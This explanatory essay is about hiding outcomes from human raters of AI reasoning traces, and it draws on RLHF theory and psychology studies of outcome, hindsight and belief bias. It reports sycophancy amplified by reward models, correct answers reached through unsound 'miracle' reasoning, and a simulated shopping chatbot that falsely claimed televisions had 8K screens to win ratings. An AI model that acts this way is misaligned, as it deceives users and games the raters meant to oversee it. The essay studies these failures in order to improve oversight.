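# Hiding the outcome from human raters so that they grade the reasoning

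## What raters see, and what can be hidden from them

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what the systems write, and use those judgements to train and test the systems. Raters often judge a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to an answer, and a conclusion, the final answer that the trace states. When people grade reasoning, they accept an argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, and they think better of a decision that happened to turn out well, which is outcome bias.

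One proposed remedy is blinding, or withholding, which means keeping chosen information about the outcome from raters until they have recorded a grade. The outcome here includes the conclusion, whether it matches a reference answer, and whatever happened afterwards. The wider problem, that human judges introduce systematic error into training, is still open. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and flawed reasoning among the causes.

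### From a rating to a training signal

Developers usually use human judgements to change an AI system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to turn those preferences into a score. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, so anything it learned from them, good or bad, affects the result.

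RLHF is now only one part of training. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward verified correctness without raters. Human judgement matters most for tasks that no program can check, and a rater's opinion of the right answer also tends to be hardest to correct on those tasks.

Random mistakes by raters shrink the score gaps a reward model learns, even when they leave the ranking unchanged. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If careful raters would pick A 80% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of about 1.39. If one label in ten then flips at random, because a rater was tired or clicked the wrong button, A's share falls to 74% and the gap to about 1.05. A still ranks higher, but more labels of the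 same quality will not restore the original gap. The size of this effect depends on the error rate, which varies from one sample to the next. As *CleanRM* (2026) explains, raters agree on clear failures to follow an instruction and err more on other comparisons.

Collecting more labels averages out raters' independent errors, but not an error that shifts many of them in the same direction. Suppose two answers are equally well reasoned, and 60% of raters choose the one whose conclusion they already believed. The reward gap between them should be zero, but the reward model learns a gap of 0.41. Hiring ten times as many raters from the same population would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about stress among raters. The effect of stress is so far a hypothesis, but the argument does not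 depend on what causes the shared error.

Training can then enlarge the shift. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard case, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(β × reward), where β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards higher reward. Suppose the original model gives the two answers above equally often. With β at 1, the favoured answer rises to 60%, which matches the raters' preference. With β at 5, it rises to 88%, so the model favours that answer much more strongly than the raters did.

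This does not always happen. If the original model almost always gives the same answer, training can shift little. The reward also has to favour the wrong responses, and often it does not. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a user pushed a mistaken answer, and had publicly available reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The average score favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the user rose on those prompts and fell on the prompts where the scores favoured correction.

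### What a rater may know

Raters see information about the outcome in several forms, and a rule that hides one form can leave the others visible.

The stated conclusion is part of the output, so hiding it from raters means editing the text before they see it.

Graders see the answer key, a reference answer they take to be correct, only if someone gives it to them, so it is easy to withhold. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators the problem, a full reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave labelers the correct final answer because it sometimes helps them resolve their own misunderstandings, but withheld the worked solution to avoid biasing them towards one path.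 This partial blinding keeps the reference solution's method from influencing labelers, but knowing the correct answer can still influence them.

An output has a later outcome only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a television, and a week after buying it the customer finds that it lacks the promised resolution. A rater who hears about this may learn something real about the advice, but is also open to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. Grading the advice before the customer discovers the problem hides the outcome from the rater, because nobody can leak a result that is not yet known.

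Nobody can hide a rater's own belief about the right answer from that rater. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, suggests that egocentric bias may lead raters to endorse responses that fit their own beliefs and worldviews. Shapira and colleagues describe a version of this called "self-agreement", in which a rater who shares the user's misconception prefers the answer that repeats it. They conjecture, but did not test, that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, and that using separate labelers would weaken it.

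The reason to hide a trace's conclusion is to limit how much a rater's firm opinion about the right answer affects the grade. The rater still holds that opinion, but has less to agree or disagree with if they can't tell what the trace concludes.

### One problem, four solutions

The quality of the reasoning can differ from the quality of the answer even in a task as small as writing 16/64 in lowest terms, where the correct answer is 1/4.

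| Solution | Steps | Stated conclusion | Grader of answers | Grader of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean division | Divide top and bottom by 16, which gives 1 and 4 | 1/4 | Rewards | Rewards |
| Slip | Divide top and bottom by 16, which gives 1 and 4, then copy the fraction upside down | 4/1 | Rejects | Rewards the steps |
| Lucky cancellation | Strike out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 | 1/4 | Rewards | Rejects |
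| Subtraction | Take 15 from top and bottom | 1/49 | Rejects | Rejects |

The two graders agree about the clean division and the subtraction but disagree about the slip and the lucky cancellation. The lucky cancellation is more worrying for training. Striking out matching digits works for 16/64 by coincidence, but it turns 13/39 into 1/9 when the right answer is 1/3. A model that earns full reward for the trick has learned a method that will fail on most other fractions.

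The slip is a slightly artificial case. In arithmetic, valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false answer, so the error must be in the last line. Uesato and colleagues count that line as a step, so by their rule the slip contains one error, at the end. Outside arithmetic, good reasoning leads to a wrong conclusion much more often. A doctor or a forecaster can weigh the evidence well and still be wrong because the evidence was misleading or a one-in-ten event occurred.

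These graders correspond to two ways of training. Outcome-based supervision gives feedback only on the final result, as the grader of answers does. Process-based supervision gives feedback on the steps of the work. Neither term specifies what the rater can see. Both Uesato's and Lightman's teams collected step-by-step labels from people who had the right answer in front of them, so their feedback was process-based but not blind to the outcome. Blinding limits what a rater sees while judging, and a developer can combine it with feedback on steps or with one overall grade for the reasoning. It is no use for a grader who only compares the final answer with the key.

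Graders who can see the final answer may drift towards grading it instead of the reasoning. In the lucky cancellation, a grader who sees the correct answer, 1/4, may read the struck-out sixes as shorthand for a division done mentally. In the slip, the same grader may see the wrong answer, 4/1, and look for errors in a division that was fine.

How often right answers rest on bad reasoning depends heavily on how many answers are possible. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use the digit trick to illustrate one of six types of flaw that they found behind a small model's correct answers. They then built a deliberately hard set of 32 questions, which the small model had only ever answered correctly through bad reasoning, and gave it to the leading models of 2025. Unsound reasoning lay behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers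 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems. On a standard mathematics test, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

The same team found something quite different when models had to choose the better of two responses. Leading models gave a flawed critique, either false or focused on trivia, with 20–30% of their correct verdicts. Guessing would get half of these verdicts right, so a correct one is weak evidence of good judgement. When a question has a thousand possible answers, a grader can infer a good deal about the steps from the answer key, and hiding the key loses that information. Much less is lost when the question is yes-or-no.

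### The proposal and the questions it raises

In the simplest version of the proposal, the rater sees the problem and the reasoning steps but not the final line, the answer key, or any information about what happened later. The rater grades the reasoning, and someone can check the answer afterwards and record a separate mark for it.

Whether hiding the outcome is worthwhile depends first on how biased raters are, and the evidence from real training data is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a human preference dataset collected by Anthropic. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, but no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

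Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked again with a grader that also recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The other pairs were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

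Without ties, the Anthropic figures come to about 59 against 41, close to the 60–40 lean in the calculation above. Not all of this preference for agreement can be counted as bias, because much of it appeared where the user was right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference was 23.4 points towards agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Both papers measure agreement with the user, which is only a proxy for agreement with the rater. The proxy is best in Chatbot Arena, where the user and the rater are the same person. Neither paper isolates how knowing the result affects a grade for reasoning. Psychologists have tested this more directly by changing only the result.

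A second doubt is whether hiding the outcome works. In the example, covering the last line of the clean division hides very little, since the step above it already gives 1 and 4. Raters who can simplify 16/64 will also have done so before reaching the end. Blinding helps more when the steps don't reveal the answer and the rater can't quickly work it out, but such a rater may also judge the steps poorly.

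Hiding the outcome also has drawbacks. With the final line covered, the clean division and the slip are the same text, so raters can't account for the copying error when they grade the reasoning. If the outcome had been hidden from Lightman's labelers, they would have lost a check on their own mistakes.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose the reverse of blinding, which is to show raters a simulation of what happens after the advice before they rate it. In their simulated marketplace, where a language model played the customer, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the customer's real benefit. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. Training on ratings given after the simulated purchase raised both satisfaction and benefit. However, those ratings measured how well the advice had served the customer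 rather than how well the assistant had reasoned with what it knew. The assistant could see the true specifications, so the bad purchase exposed a false statement. A rater who saw neither the specifications nor the result could not have caught it.

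## How knowing the result changes a grade

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reported five experiments in which people judged the same decision with different outcomes. Much later research on outcome bias builds on this work.

### One operation, two endings

Their best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him to give up a job he enjoyed, and it keeps him from travelling. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

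Readers graded the decision from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 for a decision as good as its opposite. In the instructions, Baron and Hershey reminded readers to grade the decision itself and the quality of thinking behind it. They had picked the 8% figure after a pilot study so that the choice would look difficult.

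In ordinary life, a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision, because the person judging rarely knows everything the decision maker knew. If a patient dies, the doctor may have overlooked a warning sign that the record leaves out. Baron and Hershey ruled out this inference by giving readers all the relevant information the physician had, including the odds. Readers additionally knew only the outcome, which doesn't show how well the physician reasoned, since at an 8% risk of death about 8 patients in 100 will die however carefully the physician thought. If the grade still changes with the outcome, the change is outcome bias.

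In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania graded 15 medical cases, 14 of which formed seven pairs that differed only in the result. Each student saw both versions of every pair, spaced well apart. Decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the physician's bypass decision mildly correct (0.85) when the patient lived and neither correct nor incorrect (−0.05) when he died. Across the 140 pairs of grades, students graded the successful version higher in 44.3%, the failed version higher in 9.3% and both the same in 46.4%. The ties probably hide some of the effect, since many students said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. The effect was absent in one pair, in which ordering a worthless test before treating an infected foot scored 1.15 when the patient recovered and 1.20 when he didn't.

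Later experiments addressed objections to this one. Real medical cases are more complicated than the story, so readers may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story included. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 people to grade choices between sums of money and gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the odds are all there is to know. A man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, on a scale that now ran from −30 to 30. The result of a gamble he rejected also affected his score. When he took the $200, he scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

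Another objection is that in everyday speech a "bad decision" may just mean one that ended badly. In the fourth experiment, participants therefore also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, as if prospective patients would use the prediction to choose a doctor. The instructions explained that hospital staff performed the operation and that the physician only decided on it. Baron and Hershey analysed only the ratings of people who said that the result should not affect their ratings. Even these people gave slightly higher ratings after a good result than after a bad one, by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale for the decision and 3.4 points on a 100-point scale for the physician's competence.

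The fifth experiment paired better reasoning with a worse result. The participants were 111 students on a course that Baron taught, and each saw only one ending. They imagined another student choosing twice between two decks of cards, where a red card would win $20 for both students. One deck held 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one condition, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck is mostly red. The student who lost had therefore chosen better than the student who won.

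The participants judged the opposite way. Of the 29 who saw the student win, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the student lose, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Across all conditions, only one person who showed the bias gave the result as a reason.

### Two routes from a result to a grade

A reader who learns that the man died may decide that the risk of death was always higher than 8%, and mark the physician down for taking it. This is hindsight bias, which changes the grade by changing the reader's estimate of the probability. A reader who still believes the 8% figure may also think less of the decision because the man died. Baron and Hershey were looking for this direct effect, so they stated the probabilities to keep hindsight bias out, though they concede that some readers may not have believed the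 figures. Outside the laboratory, where raters aren't told the odds, the two biases can add up.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) provides the classic evidence for hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. Four of the five groups were also told which ending had happened, but each was given a different one, so three groups were told something false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the account. Students who weren't told an ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. This was the largest difference in 24 such comparisons. Being told an ending raised its estimated likelihood in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

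Some of this rise could be honest learning. If the British won, their advantages may well have been greater than a 150-word account suggests. Fischhoff acknowledged this possibility, but two further experiments make it hard to explain the whole effect that way. In one, students read the ending but were told to answer as if they hadn't, and their estimates for the reported ending still rose by 9.2 points. In the other, they guessed the answers of fellow students who did not know the ending, and the rise was 8.7 points. Neither rise was reliably smaller than the original 10.8. Learning about the war can't justify these rises, because the correct answer depended only on what people think when they don't know how it ended.

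The ending also changed how relevant students thought particular facts were. The account said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those given no ending rated it 4.28. Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people combine the ending with everything else they know about an event so easily that they don't notice, and afterwards they can't return to how they saw things before.

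Baron and Hershey suggest that an outcome may change grades by making some arguments more salient. A death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of death, which was already an argument against operating, and that argument stays prominent when the reader tries to weigh the case afresh. They tested this by asking 41 people to rate the importance of the arguments on each side. A good result raised the weight people gave to the arguments for surgery when a physician had made the decision, but it had no such effect when the patient had decided or when the case concerned a diagnostic test. The outcome still changed the grades in those cases. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy, and concluded that salience accounts for only part of the bias.

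They offer two other explanations. Bad results are usually a sign of bad decisions, and people may apply this rule of thumb to cases where it doesn't hold. Some people also treat luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

Salience is probably the most important explanation when someone grades a long reasoning trace, because the rater has to choose which of many steps to recheck.

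### How much of the effect is error

Twenty students are a thin basis for a famous finding. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants. Each of them read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. This is also closer to the position of someone who rates an AI system's work and sees each trace with one result attached. The mean grades for the same decision were:

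| Who decided | Study | Patient lived | Operation failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In the replication, d was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. If grades followed a bell curve, which a seven-point scale can only approximate, a randomly chosen reader of the success would grade the physician higher than a randomly chosen reader of the failure about 78% of the time. The figure would be about 71% for the patient, and 50% for both if there were no bias.

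Participants' written reasons fit the idea that results make some arguments more salient. Among people who read about the physician, 16 of 177 raised ethical concerns when the operation succeeded and 29 of 175 when it failed. Presumably many of them objected to the doctor deciding for the patient, which happened in both versions.

Neither study included readers who saw no result, so the data don't show what grade a blinded rater would have given, or whether success raises the grade, failure lowers it, or both.

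It is also debatable whether these participants made a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether results ought to count, and seven said no. Aiyer and colleagues, however, asked all their participants a similar question, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average answer was about 4.3. Only 44 of the 705 people who finished the survey chose 1 or 2. Most participants therefore graded by a standard they were willing to defend. People often hold others to account for what they cause, and it can make sense to punish worse consequences more severely when nobody can be sure what the person knew. According to the law review article *Hindsight Evidence*, courts also have no consistent approach to deciding whether a result is evidence about the quality of a decision.

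Still, some of the effect does look like error. The 44 people who said that results should not count rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a d of 0.64. Their gap of 0.75 points is about two-thirds of the 1.11-point gap in the whole sample. But 44 people are too few to establish that two-thirds of the effect is error and one-third is a different standard. The 95% interval for their d runs from 0.21 to 1.08, so the effect among them could be small or as large as in the whole sample.

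The standard people said they used also depended partly on the result. Participants rated the importance of outcomes at 4.49 after reading about the physician's success and 4.13 after reading about the failure. They answered this question after grading the decision, so some may have been defending a grade they had already given. When Aiyer and colleagues asked people to explain their grades, only 116 of the 705 mentioned the outcome.

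A raffle experiment more clearly separates error from a difference in standards. In *Prospective Outcome Bias* (2020), Lewis and Simmons asked people to imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets for a $200 gift card. Some imagined holding numbers 1 to 60 and others numbers 1 to 30, and both groups imagined buying ten more tickets for $10. The winning number was 50, so the first group won and the second lost, but the extra tickets didn't affect either result. People still rated the purchase more favorably when they had won. Someone who judges decisions by their consequences has no reason to do this, because the purchase's only effect in both cases was to cost $10.

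The bypass grades most likely reflect a mixture of error and a different standard. Either is a problem for a developer who wants grades for reasoning. Clearer instructions may persuade a rater who thinks results should count, but they do little for one who already agrees that results shouldn't count and is influenced by them anyway.

### Anaesthetists and judges

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested people who come much closer to grading decisions for a living than students and online participants do. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. 112 practising anaesthesiologists judged whether the care had been appropriate. Lewis and Simmons list the study among demonstrations of outcome bias, alongside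 others from business, the military, finance and sport.

The question mattered in practice to the researchers because the cases came from a long-running project that analysed closed claims against anaesthetists to find out how often poor care was to blame. Cheney explained in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation report *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* that the project relied on independent reviewers for that judgement, and that the reviewers always knew how badly the patient had fared.

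The anaesthetists' cases are more realistic than the bypass story but less tightly controlled. A case summary leaves things out, and an experienced reader who learns of a permanent injury may infer some of what is missing, such as how long a problem went unnoticed. Baron and Hershey made this objection to an earlier experiment, in which nurses judged a colleague who had left a bed rail down. If the patient fell out, a reader could reasonably suspect that the patient had been less alert than the description suggested. The work of Caplan and colleagues is therefore good evidence that knowing the result influences expert graders, but weaker evidence that all of this influence is a mistake.

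Judges in the United States provide the best counterexample. Police need probable cause for a search, roughly a reasonable belief that it will turn up evidence of a crime. If they apply for a warrant, a judge decides whether they have probable cause before the search. If they search without one, a judge may have to apply the same standard afterwards, knowing what they found. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, ran three experiments in which 900 state and federal judges ruled on hypothetical cases, either before the search or with its result known. The rulings were similar in both conditions, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had led them to expect that judges would be unable to set the result aside.

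Knowing the result did, however, distort the judges' estimates of what the search had been likely to find. In terms of the two routes, the result changed the judged probability, but that change did not affect their decisions.

Judicial training cannot be the whole explanation, because judges do badly on similar tasks. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) found that judges had trouble disregarding settlement demands, privileged conversations with a lawyer, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record and information that prosecutors had promised not to use. This information influenced their decisions even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. They could ignore both the outcome of a search and information that police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel. But hindsight does bias judges'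 decisions about negligence, according to research summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

The legal question can't be the whole explanation either. In *Search and Reflect* (Marshall, Brank and Groscup, 2024), a study of warrantless vehicle searches, participants were more likely to find probable cause when they knew the outcome of the search.

One explanation that fits these findings is that judges decide probable cause largely by rules and precedent. They ask whether similar facts were enough in earlier cases and rely little on their own estimate of the odds, so a distorted estimate has little effect on the ruling. Negligence depends much more on how foreseeable the harm was, and hindsight distorts that judgment. People without legal training don't know the precedents, so they may judge probable cause by the odds. Knowing the rule that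 a search can't be justified by what it finds may also help judges, but they also know the rules about criminal records and privileged conversations, and that didn't stop such information from influencing them.

This account is a conjecture, since none of these experiments varied how closely rules governed the judgement. If it is right, knowing the result should sway graders who check specific points, such as whether one step follows from the step before, less than graders who give an overall impression. The readers of the bypass case and the anaesthetists all gave overall impressions.

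### Whether an instruction is enough

The simplest remedy would be to tell raters in the rating guidelines to ignore whether the answer turned out right. The evidence suggests that this is not enough on its own, though the findings are more mixed than the early studies imply.

Fischhoff asked students who knew the ending to answer as if they had not known it. This experiment is close to a direct comparison between telling people to ignore the outcome and hiding it from them, and the instruction removed at most a small part of the bias.

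Later attempts to repeat that experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an average d of 0.60. It also lists two failures. In one, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was 0.12. The other, a 2024 study by Pinto, has nearly the same topic and wording as Seda's and may use the same data. How well people can ignore a result probably varies more with the material and the population than the 1975 figures suggest.

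Fischhoff (2025) concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. But Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) note in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* that other strategies for reducing bias have worked in various areas.

Judges have long told jurors to disregard information they shouldn't have heard, and appeal courts generally presume that jurors do so. Wistrich and colleagues question that presumption. They cite the American judge Learned Hand, who called the task a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers, and quote a review of 45 years of jury research that found such instructions generally ineffective and sometimes counterproductive. They think the best protection is to keep the information from jurors altogether.

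Telling raters to ignore the result can fail even when they are willing, because people are poor at noticing when a result has influenced them. Four of the students in Baron and Hershey's first experiment said they had not taken results into account, but their grades were higher after good results, by 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43 points. If a bad result has drawn a rater's attention to a weak step, the rater has to work out whether the step would have looked weak anyway, and has no way to check.

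An instruction can at least make clear which question raters should answer. That could matter a good deal for people like the online participants in the 2023 replication, most of whom thought results should count. Aiyer and colleagues asked them only to evaluate the decision, and did not test whether an explicit rule against using the result would have narrowed the gap.

Giving raters a specific task seems to work better than telling them what to avoid. Fischhoff thinks that helping people reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce hindsight bias. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing it from the decision maker's point of view at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision makers' intentions before people gave their ratings reduced outcome bias but did not remove it. The equivalent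 for a reasoning trace would be to have raters write down what information the model had at each step before they grade it. This takes raters more time than hiding the result.

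## How a rater's own answer affects the grade for reasoning

Raters who don't know the result usually still have an opinion about the right answer, and that opinion can also affect their grades. Psychologists call this belief bias and study it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Whether the conclusion follows depends only on logic, so experimenters can tell when belief has led someone to misjudge an argument.

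### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic short passages written like current-affairs articles. The students had to say whether a conclusion necessarily followed if everything in the passage was true. Without the surrounding text, two of the arguments ran roughly like this:

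- No cigarettes are cheap, but some addictive things are. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No addictive things are cheap, but some cigarettes are. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The top argument is valid, because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. The bottom one is invalid, because its premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Both have the same true conclusion. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the logic of each argument the same but changes the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive", which is hard to believe.

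Evans and colleagues ran three experiments with arguments of this kind. The table gives the percentage of arguments that students accepted.

| Argument | Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid | Believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
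| Invalid | Unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students judged arguments correctly 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when they conflicted. The later experiments ruled out some explanations based on how the arguments were worded, and accuracy in the conflicting cases rose to 48% and 43%, still no better than chance. For the third experiment, Evans and colleagues also rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, but belief still had a large effect.

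In the second experiment, 48 students explained their verdicts, and 29 of them accepted the valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion. Of these 29, 24 mentioned both premises. Of the 19 who rejected the argument, only 1 mentioned both premises, and 14 brought in irrelevant information. Evans and colleagues could not tell how far these explanations described the students' reasoning and how far they justified verdicts the students had already reached.

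The bias also didn't seem to be limited to particular people. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one argument, 9 accepted the other, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first. The sample was only 32 students, but if raters behave like this, a developer can't fix the problem by finding and dropping biased raters.

### Whether belief moves a threshold or blurs the difference

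Belief mattered more for invalid arguments than for valid ones. In the second experiment, students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 20 percentage points when they believed the conclusion and by 49 when they didn't. For decades most psychologists took this pattern to mean that people reason worse about conclusions they believe. One explanation Evans and colleagues offered is that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. They compared this with an earlier finding that people accept research when its results suit them and criticise its methods when they don't, which is also a worry in peer review.

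Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this reading in 2010. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) explain the challenge in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* and test it on much more data. The challenge rests on a simple model of judgement, in which a person answers "valid" when an argument feels convincing enough to pass a threshold. Valid arguments feel more convincing than invalid ones on average, but the two kinds overlap. Belief might lower the threshold, so that people accept more arguments of both kinds. It might also make the two kinds feel more similar, so that people become worse at telling them apart, an ability psychologists call discrimination.

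We can't tell which of these has happened from the gap between two acceptance rates. Suppose valid arguments feel one unit stronger than invalid ones on average, and the perceived strength of each kind follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A person whose threshold lies midway between the averages accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the threshold drops by one and a half units, the same person accepts 98% and 84%, and the gap shrinks to 14 points even though their ability to tell the two kinds apart hasn't changed.

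Dube, Rotello and Heit therefore also asked people how confident they were in each verdict. Confidence ratings indicate what the same people would have accepted under stricter and looser thresholds, so researchers can separately estimate how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The researchers concluded that belief affects only the threshold.

Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies of this type, with 993 participants. They estimated the distance between valid and invalid arguments at 0.62 standard deviations for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. At those distances, a person shown one valid and one invalid argument would pick the valid one about 67% of the time when the conclusions were believable and 68% when they were unbelievable. So on average, people distinguished valid from invalid arguments almost equally well in both cases. The same model gives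 a larger difference for the second experiment in the 1983 data, with distances of about 0.7 and 1.4, but those samples were small and the pooled studies don't reproduce the difference.

Researchers also disagree about whether a believable conclusion lowers the threshold for accepting an argument or makes every argument that leads to it feel stronger. Either would produce the same acceptance rates. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to tell the two apart by showing 40 people only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believable arguments simply felt stronger, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and both would accept about the same share. The group with believable conclusions accepted more, which favours the threshold explanation. The dispute matters little to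 someone who wants to use the grades, since in both explanations a believable conclusion shifts valid and invalid arguments by the same amount relative to the threshold.

### What a developer could correct afterwards

It matters much more whether a rater's belief shifts the grades or makes the rater worse at telling good reasoning from bad. If it only shifts the grades, a developer can ask raters for their own answers, measure how much more lenient they are towards traces that agree with them, and subtract the difference. In the earlier example of two equally well-reasoned answers, the developer can remove the false gap of 0.41 by adding a term to the reward model for agreement with the rater. Comparing two traces that reach the same conclusion requires no correction, because any leniency applies equally to both.

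This correction has practical limits. Raters are often right, so sound traces will agree with them more often than unsound ones. A model fitted only to the ratings can't separate the preference for agreement from the preference for quality, so the developer needs some traces whose quality is already known. Leniency also makes each approval less informative. In the bell-curve example, a verdict of "valid" multiplies the odds that the argument is valid by 2.2 under the stricter threshold, but only by about 1.2 under the looser one.

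If raters' grades don't distinguish valid reasoning from invalid reasoning, no correction afterward can recover the difference. In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, students accepted 92% of the arguments with believable conclusions, whether the arguments were valid or not. Nobody could tell from those verdicts which arguments were valid, and collecting more verdicts like them wouldn't help. The only remedy is to change what raters see or how they work before they grade.

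The average result from the 22 studies might suggest that correcting the grades afterwards is enough. However, the average conceals a difference between people. For 182 participants in one of the studies, Trippas and colleagues also had scores on a short test of trick questions. One of them says that 100 workers need 100 days to make 100 widgets, and asks how long 5 workers need to make 5. The tempting answer is 5 days, but the right one is 100. The 111 people who got at least one question right were much better at judging syllogisms, but they also lost more when they believed the conclusion:

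| Group | Distance, unbelievable conclusions | Distance, believable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one trick question right | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| None right | 0.49 | 0.55 |

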